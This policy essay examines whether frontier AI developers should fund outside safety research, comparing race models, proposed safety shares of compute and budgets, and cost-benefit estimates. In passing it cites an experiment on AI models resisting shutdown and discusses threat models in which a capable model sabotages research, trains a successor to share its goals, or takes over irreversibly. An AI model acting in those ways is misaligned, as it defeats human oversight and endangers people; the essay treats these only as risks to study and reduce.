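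Sharing can also be riskier than the argument assumes. If someone steals a copy of a frontier model's weights from a university, the research may have caused the sort of harm it was meant to prevent. Sharing user records can expose private conversations. These risks are reasons to control how researchers use weights and records, for instance by having them work on the developer's own machines. Developers have already accepted this principle by agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

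The duty to rescue also has no obvious stopping point when applied to AI developers. We ask a rescuer to throw a rope once, but a safety researcher can always use another thousand chip-hours or another month with the model. The duty helps identify what a developer should share, but not how much is enough.

### Why some of the work should go to outsiders

Suppose a developer accepts that it creates a risk, doubles its own safety team, and publishes everything the team finds. It has paid to reduce the risk and supplied a public good. Why should it also support people it doesn't employ?

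1. Developers, governments and the public use safety research to decide whether a model is safe enough to train and release.
2. A developer has a financial interest in findings that let it go ahead, and in leaving some questions alone.
3. That interest can affect which questions its researchers study, which results it publishes and how it describes them.
4. Outsiders can check a developer's findings and study what it neglects, if they have the resources.
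5. Therefore, part of what developers owe for safety research should go to outsiders.

Developers have a clear financial interest, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice on AI regulation partly on the assumption that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Whether this financial interest changes the research is an empirical question. There is evidence from other industries that funders can influence findings, and OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is an example of neglect. The public can end up knowing less about how to control AI systems smarter than people even if nobody falsifies a result.

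Developers sometimes publish unwelcome results, as OpenAI did in its work with MIT on loneliness. But outsiders can't tell how many studies a company chose not to run, or ran but didn't publish.

Palisade's shutdown experiment and the Betley team's work on insecure code are good evidence that outsiders can find important things. Outsiders can also compare several companies' models, which is awkward for an employee of one of them.

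In-house teams have strong advantages. They can study a model months before anyone else sees it, ask the engineers how they trained it, and change the training when something goes wrong. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers are best placed to come up with new safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. If a dollar buys three times as much research inside the company as outside, sending it to a university looks wasteful.

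Part of that advantage comes from the developer's own choice to keep outsiders out, and would shrink if it gave them access. More importantly, in-house and outside research aren't interchangeable. Investors want an audit even though a company's accountants know its books far better than the auditor does. Ten more in-house studies can't replace one independent check, because readers would have the same reason to doubt all ten. Schuett and colleagues similarly combine inside and outside work, with developers deciding how to meet broad safety principles while regulators and other third parties watch closely.

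The in-house advantage is a reason for developers to keep doing most safety research themselves, and for outsiders to concentrate on checking that research and on questions companies neglect. Developer funding could also weaken the independence it is meant to support, since researchers who need next year's grant may hesitate to embarrass the donor. A contribution serves its purpose only if the donor can't withdraw it from researchers who report unfavorable findings.

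### The handicap to careful developers

If the most careful developer gives away compute and its rivals don't, it has less for capability research, and a less careful rival may overtake it. The contribution would then have made everyone less safe. Economists have built several models of AI races, but none includes a contribution to outside research, so they help to test this worry only by analogy.

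How much a contribution slows a developer depends on where it gets the compute. In Gan's paper on allocating compute, a developer that takes it from customers reaches every level of capability on the same date as it would have without contributing, but its customers get less service. A developer that takes it from capability research falls behind, though perhaps not by much. In the racing paper, Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, and that the company's stock of chips keeps growing. A developer with half its compute in capability research takes 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan's formula implies that giving away 5 percent of its total compute, all from capability research, would delay the developer by about 18 days.

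Gan also assumes that arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. With three equal developers, if the rivals carried on as before, being 18 days late would cut the contributor's chance from 33.3 percent to about 32.3 percent, or to about 31.4 percent if a lead mattered twice as much. These numbers are rough because Gan chose the value of a lead to reproduce an assumed level of racing. If the first to arrive took everything, 18 days could decide the race. Still, on these assumptions, contributing a few percent only slightly lowers a developer's chance of winning.

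A developer that makes a much deeper cut is in a different position. Gan models three developers that each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, then works out how the other two respond when one cuts back.

| Careful developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three adopt its share |
|---|---|---|---|
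| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one careful developer holds back, its rivals slow down a little, so the risk falls. But the reduction is only 27 to 30 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every developer. Small cuts can also provoke rivals to speed up. With three developers, this happens when the prize for winning is worth less than three times what a developer would have anyway.

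The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also treats each developer's safety spending as fixed and ignores its income from customers, so the model can't be used to judge whether real developers spend too little on safety.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more optimistic about one company acting alone. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. According to an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer course should lead its rivals to slow down too. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge would be a poor example of such a commitment, since the company reassessed the team's compute every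 quarter. A contract that handed over chips in advance would be more convincing.

The same model is also a reason for caution about charging the whole industry. Above a critical number of firms, each may keep racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hit it anyway. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at that number. With only a few firms, UChicago Harris explains, extra resources may improve safety because firms can pursue it alongside speed. Taking resources from a few large developers could therefore make them less careful, while doing so in a crowded industry could reduce the risk. However, the firms in the model decide once and can't respond as the race unfolds.

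Jensen and colleagues look at the price of compute, which is a helpful way to think about a levy. A developer that must give away one chip-hour for every ten it uses is in effect paying 10 percent more for compute. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, and a disaster costs all of them. The two production equations are:

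p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ

Here p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster (s = 3 means three to one, or 75 percent), and Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute used for each. A and B measure how productive that compute is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with more of it. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses the term *safety tax* for the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one, and a high θ means a high safety tax.

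If a developer halves both uses of compute, s, the odds of avoiding disaster, changes by a factor of 0.5^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that each output grows with the square root of compute. When θ is 2, the odds rise by 41 percent, because the less capable model is much easier to make safe. When θ is 0.5, they fall by 16 percent, because the loss of safety research outweighs the drop in capability. Jensen and colleagues find the same pattern when identical developers choose their best strategies, in that a higher price for compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Whether a levy makes developers' own models safer therefore depends on θ, which nobody has measured well.

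They also study what happens when compute gets cheaper for one developer but not for another. This bears on the handicap objection, because a contribution by one developer alone makes compute relatively cheaper for its rivals. In the model, such a contribution is reliably worse for safety when it comes from the more careful developer only if two conditions hold: the rival thinks safety is far easier than the careful developer does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two differ less, helping the less careful developer can be safer, because a reckless company with a comfortable lead feels less pressure to cut corners, and a cautious one doesn't cut many even when it is behind.

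These results are less secure than a proof, because Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for selected values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. In the model, compute is the only input, each developer chooses once, and none can enter or leave the race. The model also leaves out the effects of the research that the contribution funds. If outside research made everyone's safety work more productive, A would rise for every developer, and the benefit could outweigh the effect of more expensive compute.

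Gan does consider what happens when safety research becomes more productive. If it yields a quarter more knowledge each month and developers keep to the same speed, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But because speed is now less dangerous, developers put more compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 66 percent, which loses about a quarter of the reduction.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about better safety research. In their model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Neither firm runs any risk while the more capable one stays below a steadily rising safety threshold, but once it passes the threshold, a disaster could ruin both. Both firms race if the danger beyond the threshold is low, only mutual restraint is stable if it is high, and either can happen in between.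 If the threshold rises faster, restraint is stable in more cases, because firms can grow quickly while staying below it. But restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, and even very rapid safety progress doesn't rule out racing. The model also takes the speed of safety progress as given and nobody has to pay for it, so it can't show whether firms would fund safety research.

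### Moral, conditional and enforceable duties

A developer can owe a contribution in at least three senses. It has a *moral duty* if it ought to contribute regardless of what its rivals do, a *conditional duty* if it ought to contribute only when they do too, and an *enforceable duty* if the state may force it to contribute. People who argue about whether developers "should" contribute often have different duties in mind.

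The case for a plain moral duty is strongest for contributions that require little of a developer. Letting vetted researchers read a model's full reasoning, or funding studies that cost a fraction of a percent of revenue, can't plausibly make a developer fall behind its competitors. A driver who could brake safely isn't excused because other drivers are speeding. A developer that believes its own warnings about the danger would need a better reason than competition to refuse such requests.

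Giving away a large share of compute is different, because a developer that alone gave away a third of its chips might lose its lead and, if Gan's figures are roughly right, get only part of the benefit that a common rule would bring. Such a company can reasonably say that it will contribute if the others will. But a conditional duty would be worthless if every company could satisfy it by waiting. A developer that relies on this excuse should at least say publicly what it would give and on what conditions, and support a rule that would bind everyone. In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita makes the related point that firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

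A joint promise isn't enough if nobody can rely on it. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers at each company: internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and a board committee. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. An outside auditor could do some of the checking that justifies outside research, but none of the four layers provides money or compute for independent researchers.

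State enforcement needs a stronger justification than a moral duty does, since people have many moral duties, such as gratitude, that no government should enforce. Compulsion is easier to justify when a company puts others at risk without their consent, and when everyone would benefit if all paid but nobody would benefit from paying first. Both conditions apply to research on catastrophic risks from AI, if the risks are as serious as developers often claim. A developer's wealth alone justifies only an ordinary tax. The fact that it holds the models can justify requiring it to give outside researchers access, but the state would then have to protect the developer's secrets and its users' privacy.

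A national law would bind only the developers within its reach, so the handicap objection also applies between countries. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that traditional regulation is largely not an option in the United States because people see it as holding back only American firms. They would rather use tax credits to make safety research profitable, and recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public work on AI safety. Credits avoid the handicap, but they shift part of the cost to taxpayers, who didn't create the risk. They would also do little for outside researchers if companies could claim them for their own staff.

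A company also has to be able to tell whether it has complied. A statute that required developers to "support safety research" would be nearly as hard to violate as the White House commitments of 2023. Legislators would have to name an amount, and the arguments for a contribution give them no basis for choosing between 1 percent and 30 percent.

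## The shares that have been proposed

Several groups have proposed shares, ranging from 5 percent to one third. They calculate these shares from different totals, so a higher percentage doesn't always mean more money or more chips. The best-known proposals don't reserve any of the share for outside researchers, although one would let a developer meet its whole obligation by donating compute to them.

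### One third of research budgets

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton did much of the early work behind today's AI, and most of their co-authors were academics. In May 2024, the journal Science published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which kept the one-third figure.

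A company could follow this advice without helping any outsider, since it could spend the whole third on its own staff. Public funders usually pay for work at universities, so their third would mostly reach outside researchers, but at taxpayers' expense. In the Science version, Bengio and colleagues also wanted regulators to make developers give external auditors on-site access to inspect and retrain models from the start of development. That would be a contribution of access, though its purpose was auditing and nobody expressed it as a share.

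The one-third figure was meant to match spending on capability research, and both versions describe it as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if a company divides its R&D budget only between capabilities and safety, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. The two amounts are equal only if another third goes to something else, such as product design. "Comparable" may mean only that the sums should be of the same order, and "at least" allows for more than a third.

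Neither version includes a calculation that leads to one third. The Science version ends the sentence with a reference to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. But in the October version the same reference comes in the next sentence, after the words "Addressing these problems", so it was probably meant to support the list of problems, not the fraction. The Science version also adds one statistic, an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. That is a good reason to think safety research is small, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a third and a tenth.

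The range of work that would count is also wide. The October version lists five research areas, including overseeing models that can produce convincing falsehoods and understanding models' inner workings. The Science version lists nine, including reducing bias and building defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. A company with a large cybersecurity business might already be partway to the proposed third.

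### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The same fraction soon appeared in a statement by Chinese and Western scientists who met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In the statement, which is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they called on leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI R&D spending to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

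This proposal does mention outsiders, but governments would pay for them. The governments' share is probably a third of public spending on AI research, though the proposal doesn't make this clear. In most countries, that would be far less than a third of what the companies spend.

Six of the signatories, including Bengio, had also co-written the October paper, so the statement is weak evidence that two groups arrived at one third independently. It is better evidence that people from rival countries could agree on that share.

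The scientists repeated the figure in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* calls on both AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, two Chinese companies that develop AI models, signed it. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* found their signatures notable because neither had previously expressed major concern about frontier risks, but pointed out that the statement was not binding and did not commit their companies to any concrete measure.

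At the Venice dialogue in September 2024, participants focused on enforcing the red lines they had drawn in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they wanted developers to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems would not cross those lines. Such a rule requires developers to achieve a result but does not set how much they must spend to achieve it.

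One third is now mainly a point of reference. Gan lists it beside OpenAI's 20 percent pledge as a forerunner of more recent proposals. Anthropic estimated that safety made up 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, which is less than a fifth of the proposed share. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A third of that is about $2 billion, compared with the rough estimate of $390 million for its safety computing. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, since it may count less work as safety than Bengio and his co-authors would.

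### Minimum shares of compute

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems do themselves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, gives the most detailed numbers since then. The group wrote it in about a week and describes its proposals as tentative.

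The proposal is mainly meant to slow capability research, and some of the compute this frees would go to safety research. The simplest measure is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The government could then let training resume under minimum compute shares. The group gives the example of 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Because developers could otherwise do capability research under the name of customer service, they would have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from other companies.

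A developer could meet the 25 percent by doing the research itself or by donating the compute to outside safety non-profits, so outsiders could receive a quarter of the developer's compute or none of it. The group credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the idea.

The 25 percent here is a larger demand than one third of R&D because it applies to all compute. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, it would have come to about $2.2 billion, slightly more than the $2 billion above. The proposals differ more in how they treat capability research, which could still receive twice as much as safety under a one-third rule but would receive a fifth as much as safety under the AI Futures shares.

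#### What "transparent" requires

A regulator that sets a minimum for safety research has to know which research is about safety. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very hard, because companies know far more than regulators and most research mixes safety with capabilities. It would instead require companies to publish the research they do with the compute set aside for safety. A developer that used this compute to improve its models' capabilities would pay the whole cost, and its rivals would get the results for free. The free-riding that normally discourages safety research would then discourage using the compute for capability research.

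By default, a developer would have to publish the results of everything it ran on the safety compute, along with all the code except for exemptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals the design of its models. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would have full access to the records and would be instructed to make sure that any progress on capabilities became public.

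The group admits that requiring companies to publish their code could make the research less useful. A company may keep its newest methods out of the experiments, so the findings may not apply to the models that matter most. The group therefore considers an alternative in which auditors check that the work is about safety and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights. The government would then adjust the minimum accordingly.

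Publication would help outsiders even if a developer donated no chips. A university could rerun the published code or look for mistakes in it, and such checking is part of the reason for outside research. A secretive developer might prefer to donate chips, since a non-profit has no trade secrets to give away. But the proposal doesn't require the developer to provide access to its own models too, so the non-profit might have to use the chips on open-weight models.

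#### Where the percentages come from

The AI Futures Project offers 70 and 25 percent as examples. It chose the combination for "a balance of feasibility and safety", and says that the customer minimum alone would be enough to slow the frontier. It did not derive the 25 percent from an estimate of how much safety research the world needs. The group then put the shares into its forecasting model and assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In the model, capabilities therefore get the equivalent of 10 percent of compute, twice the 5 percent that the rule allows.

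The group would start with the lowest figure, a safety minimum of about 5 percent, because that is "low enough that you'd be fine even if all of it" went to capabilities. It would work out the publication rules at that level. If the scheme produced safety progress without much capability progress, the government could raise the minimum to about 25 percent. For now, the group recommends a pilot at 5 to 20 percent.

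The full shares are meant to apply later. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether pacing should begin earlier.

A 5 percent minimum might barely change how much safety research a careful company does. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety work may already use a little over 4 percent of its total compute. The minimum would add a duty to publish the work or give the compute away.

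### Limits on models and on risk

As an alternative to compute shares, the AI Futures Project suggests a rule that companies may use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least a set number of months earlier, "perhaps 9 months". This would delay the point at which a very capable model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research should find the rule easy to accept, because if they are right it would barely slow companies' research. The rule would give outsiders nothing, although the government could combine it with the safety minimum.

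The group's ideal, if governments could run it well, is a ceiling on risk. Several independent assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work in a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit. The example is 1 percent a month, and unlike the compute shares it has a derivation:

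1. AI systems take 18 months at full speed to get from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
2. At that speed the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent.
3. With the regime in place, the United States could reduce this to about 40 percent and stay ahead of China.
4. Three companies at the frontier for 18 months make 54 company-months, so each company may incur roughly 1 percent a month.

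The arithmetic is sound for 18 months. At 1 percent a month, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99^54, or 58 percent, which leaves a total risk of 42 percent. But 18 months is the time at full speed, and the purpose is to slow down. If the same progress took 36 months, a constant 1 percent would allow a total risk of 66 percent, and the ceiling would have to be about 0.5 percent a month to bring the total back to 40 percent. The inputs are also guesses, which the group says it gives only as examples. It acknowledges that the limit is enormously high by aviation standards, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

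A risk ceiling does not set a contribution rate. A developer would fund whatever research lowered the assessors' risk estimates, whether by its own staff or by outsiders, and would have no reason to fund research that would only become useful in ten years. The group concedes that its scheme may not do enough for long-run safety research, which is one reason someone might want a fixed share as well.

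### Moving resources once research becomes dangerous

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded to the same open letter with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work. The company could use them to serve more customers and build new applications, or to do research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient to them.

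They set no rate for this. They ask what the best use of the freed resources would be and whether the government should try to influence it, but answer neither question. A company could satisfy them by moving all the freed resources to paying customers, so safety research, including research by outsiders, would be guaranteed nothing.

Fist and colleagues observe that people disagree about pacing partly because they make different predictions about how far automation will go. An advantage of the conditional form is that someone who expects the dangerous threshold to stay out of reach can still agree to a rule that applies only beyond it. The drawback for safety research is that the money arrives only after the danger has appeared, and some of the work may take years.

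Some of their other recommendations would instead have taxpayers pay for safety research inside the developers. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to be able to sign contracts with frontier companies to support priority research, for example by subsidising compute for the companies' alignment teams.

### Comparing the numbers

| Proposal | Rate and base | Who pays | What outsiders receive | Reason for the number |
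|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least one third of AI R&D budgets | Large technology companies and public funders | Nothing certain from companies | Comparable to capability funding |
| Ditchley Park statement | At least one third of AI R&D; "the same proportion" from governments | Leading developers and governments | Government funding | None |
| Beijing statement | At least one third of AI R&D budgets | Developers and government funders | Nothing certain from developers | None |
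| AI Futures Project, pilot | 5 to 20% of all compute | Frontier developers | Published work, and any compute developers donate | 5% would do little harm if misused |
| AI Futures Project, full shares | 25% of all compute for safety, 70% for customers | Frontier developers | As in the pilot | Balance of feasibility and safety |
| AI Futures Project, model limit | Research only with models at least 9 months old | Frontier developers | Nothing | Best guess |
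| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | 1% existential risk a month for each company | Frontier developers | Nothing certain | Derived from guesses about total risk |
| Fist and colleagues | No rate; resources in dangerous automated research | Developers, with government incentives | Nothing certain | No number |

Only the 1 percent risk ceiling was calculated, and it doesn't set an amount of research. The 5 percent starting point is supported by an argument, but the other shares are round figures chosen to show how seriously companies should take safety.

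Some readers took the one-third figure in that spirit. In *The actual statement*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong welcomed the Ditchley Park text, saying it was the first time they had seen safety "emphasized as a budgetary commitment". They thought it would widen the range of ideas that people take seriously.

Estimates based on the cost of particular tasks give very different numbers. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost to a developer of safety tests that the law might require. It guesses that METR and Apollo Research, non-profits that run similar tests, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a large company to replicate their work. The next generation of models might cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most about a thousandth to that cost. People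 at AI companies told the author that most of the burden would be in complexity and personnel.

Shares of a thousandth and a third can both be reasonable, because the smaller pays for a known set of tests and the larger for research on problems that nobody knows how to solve. The gap between them shows the risk of choosing a percentage before deciding what the money should buy.

The usual defence of a round number, that people can agree on it, is fairly convincing. Scientists from China and the West agreed to one third within weeks of its first publication, and they probably still wouldn't have agreed on a share derived from the probability of catastrophe. NATO's target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence is a poor guide to what any one army needs, but it let every member see which others were falling short.

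NATO members share a definition of defence spending, but the one-third call has no equivalent because AI developers have no common definition of safety research. If each company decides for itself what to count, a round figure such as one third or OpenAI's 20 percent is no easier to monitor than 31.7 percent.

The case for a fixed share is stronger than the case for a formula that depends on judgments about risk. The AI Futures Project points out that compute rules apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't easily use them to punish a company it dislikes, and that corruption is easier to catch when the rule is unambiguous. Nobody could prove that a risk assessor's judgment was biased. The first number chosen for the share will probably be wrong, but it could be changed every year without losing these advantages.

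A legislature that wanted to fund outside researchers would still have to decide how much of any safety share to give them. Even a small portion could make a difference. A tenth of the 5 percent minimum would have come to about $45 million from Anthropic alone in the first half of 2026, well above the roughly $27.5 million in gifts to outside safety research that several developers have announced since 2023.

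## Calculating an amount from the size of the risk

Economists have a standard way to decide how much to spend on reducing a danger, and none of the proposed percentages came from it. Society should keep spending until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of risk reduction. Let x be total spending on safety, p(x) the probability of a catastrophe after spending that much, and L the loss in dollars if the catastrophe happens. The sum of the spending and the expected loss, x + p(x) × L, is lowest when

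−p′(x) × L = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the probability from one more dollar of spending. It is negative if spending helps, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. If the left side is above 1, society should spend more. If it is below 1 even for the first dollar, the right amount is zero.

American agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion, so $1 billion of safety research would be worth funding if it lowered the chance of that outcome by one in 3.4 million. Nobody knows how to measure an effect so small. The amount worth spending also depends on how much research would reduce the risk, not only on the size of the risk, so even a 50 percent risk would justify no research if research could not reduce it.

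### Jones's model of what society should spend

Jones applies this rule to a whole country. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person would pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger arrives once in the next two decades, spreading that amount over the period comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

That is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. To allow for spending that removes only part of it, Jones imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either dies out or survives. The best division satisfies

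u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction the person gives up by consuming one dollar less. On the right, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. This is the same rule as before, except that it counts the cost as lost consumption, which hurts more as there is less of it. It can be rearranged as

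s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of remaining life as a multiple of consumption. Jones first tries cautious numbers. If η is 0.01, the risk is 1 percent and v is 180 ($10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000), the right side is 1.8 percent.

A full solution needs a formula for how the risk responds to spending. Jones uses

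δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−ax)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, which is 1 percent in the baseline. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and φ is one half. The number *a* measures how fast spending works, and Jones sets it so that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones's slides from August 2025 give this as a cut from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

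With those inputs, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows how this share changes if one input is different.

| Case | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
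| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Counting one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better methods of reducing the risk do not always call for more money. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, the share falls below the baseline because less spending is needed. Only the last row gives any weight to people not yet born, and it shows how much a little concern for them adds. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

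Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a starting risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly when the risk was small and hard to reduce. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. In the slides, Jones calls a third of that, about $100 billion, straightforward to justify.

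### A mismatch in the baseline

The baseline answer seems to break the rule it is based on. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower each person's chance of dying by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The first dollars spent reduce the risk slightly more than the average dollar, but each still buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. On these inputs, the right amount to spend is zero, and spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost several times what it was worth.

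The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the model, spending is a share of ten years' income, while the value of life is 180 times a single year's consumption, which is only 18 times ten years' consumption. Jones spreads the cost over the years in the introductory calculation but apparently not in the equation behind the table.

In that equation, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten. With the lower value, the 8.3 percent of GDP listed for a risk of 0.5 percent is therefore the answer for a risk of 5 percent, and the 15.8 percent is the answer for a risk of 10 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent.

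People who accept the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent, and who think the danger will come within about ten years, can accept Jones's conclusion that society should spend a great deal. People who think the risk is 1 percent can reach that conclusion only if they believe safety spending works better than Jones assumes.

The formula spreads the effect of spending fairly evenly over trillions of dollars, so the first billion counts for hardly any more than the next. In most fields, though, the first billion pays for the best researchers working on the most obvious problems. The model was built to assess whether a country should spend whole percentage points of its GDP, and it is a poor guide to whether a developer should give a university another $10 million.

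### Gan's model of one developer's compute

Gan follows the developer described earlier over the 18 months from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The developer starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which has a 75 percent chance of happening at the starting shares.

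Some of the danger builds up with each month that a capable model is in use. The rest comes from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both, and Gan assumes that the pace of learning depends on the safety share, s, as follows:

y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

At the starting share of 5 percent, y is 1. Half the learning needs no dedicated compute, since the developer learns something by studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so quadrupling the safety compute doubles that half. Going from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning overall by about a fifth.

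Each month adds 0.086 × y to a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger at any moment is multiplied by e^(−S). At a 5 percent share, S reaches 1.55 after 18 months, which cuts the danger at that point to 21 percent of its level with no knowledge. At 14.8 percent, y is 1.36 and S reaches 2.11, which cuts it to 12 percent. Over the whole period, the larger share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent.

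The 14.8 percent comes from a limit that Gan chose on what customers may lose. They give up 11.5 percent of the value of their service over the 18 months, and their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. (They lose proportionally less value than compute because the first uses of a chip are worth more to them than the last.) If customers accept a larger loss, safety gets more:

| Value of service customers lose | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe, constant share | Chance of catastrophe, more spent early |
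|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The last two safety shares follow from Gan's formula for customers' losses. With a constant share, each extra point of compute for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.8 points between the first two rows, 1.1 between the next two and 0.6 between the last two. The marginal rule would pick the share at which a further reduction in risk is no longer worth the lost service. But Gan measures service on an index that has no price in dollars, so we can't find that share from the model. The model is more useful for working out when to spend the compute and whom to take it from.

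#### Spending early

The same loss of service reduces risk more if most of it comes early. In the best schedule that Gan found with an 11.5 percent loss, safety starts with more than a third of the compute and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51.0 percent. A cruder schedule, which gives safety 25.8 percent of the compute for the first three tenths of the capability range and 5 percent after that, lowers it to 52.1 percent.

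Early safety work protects against every later system. Setting aside a given share of chips for it also takes less service from customers early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. The advantage of starting early would shrink, and could reverse, if safety research became much more productive once researchers had more capable models to study. In Gan's model, research productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the period for that to happen, and even that might not be enough.

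#### Customers or capability research

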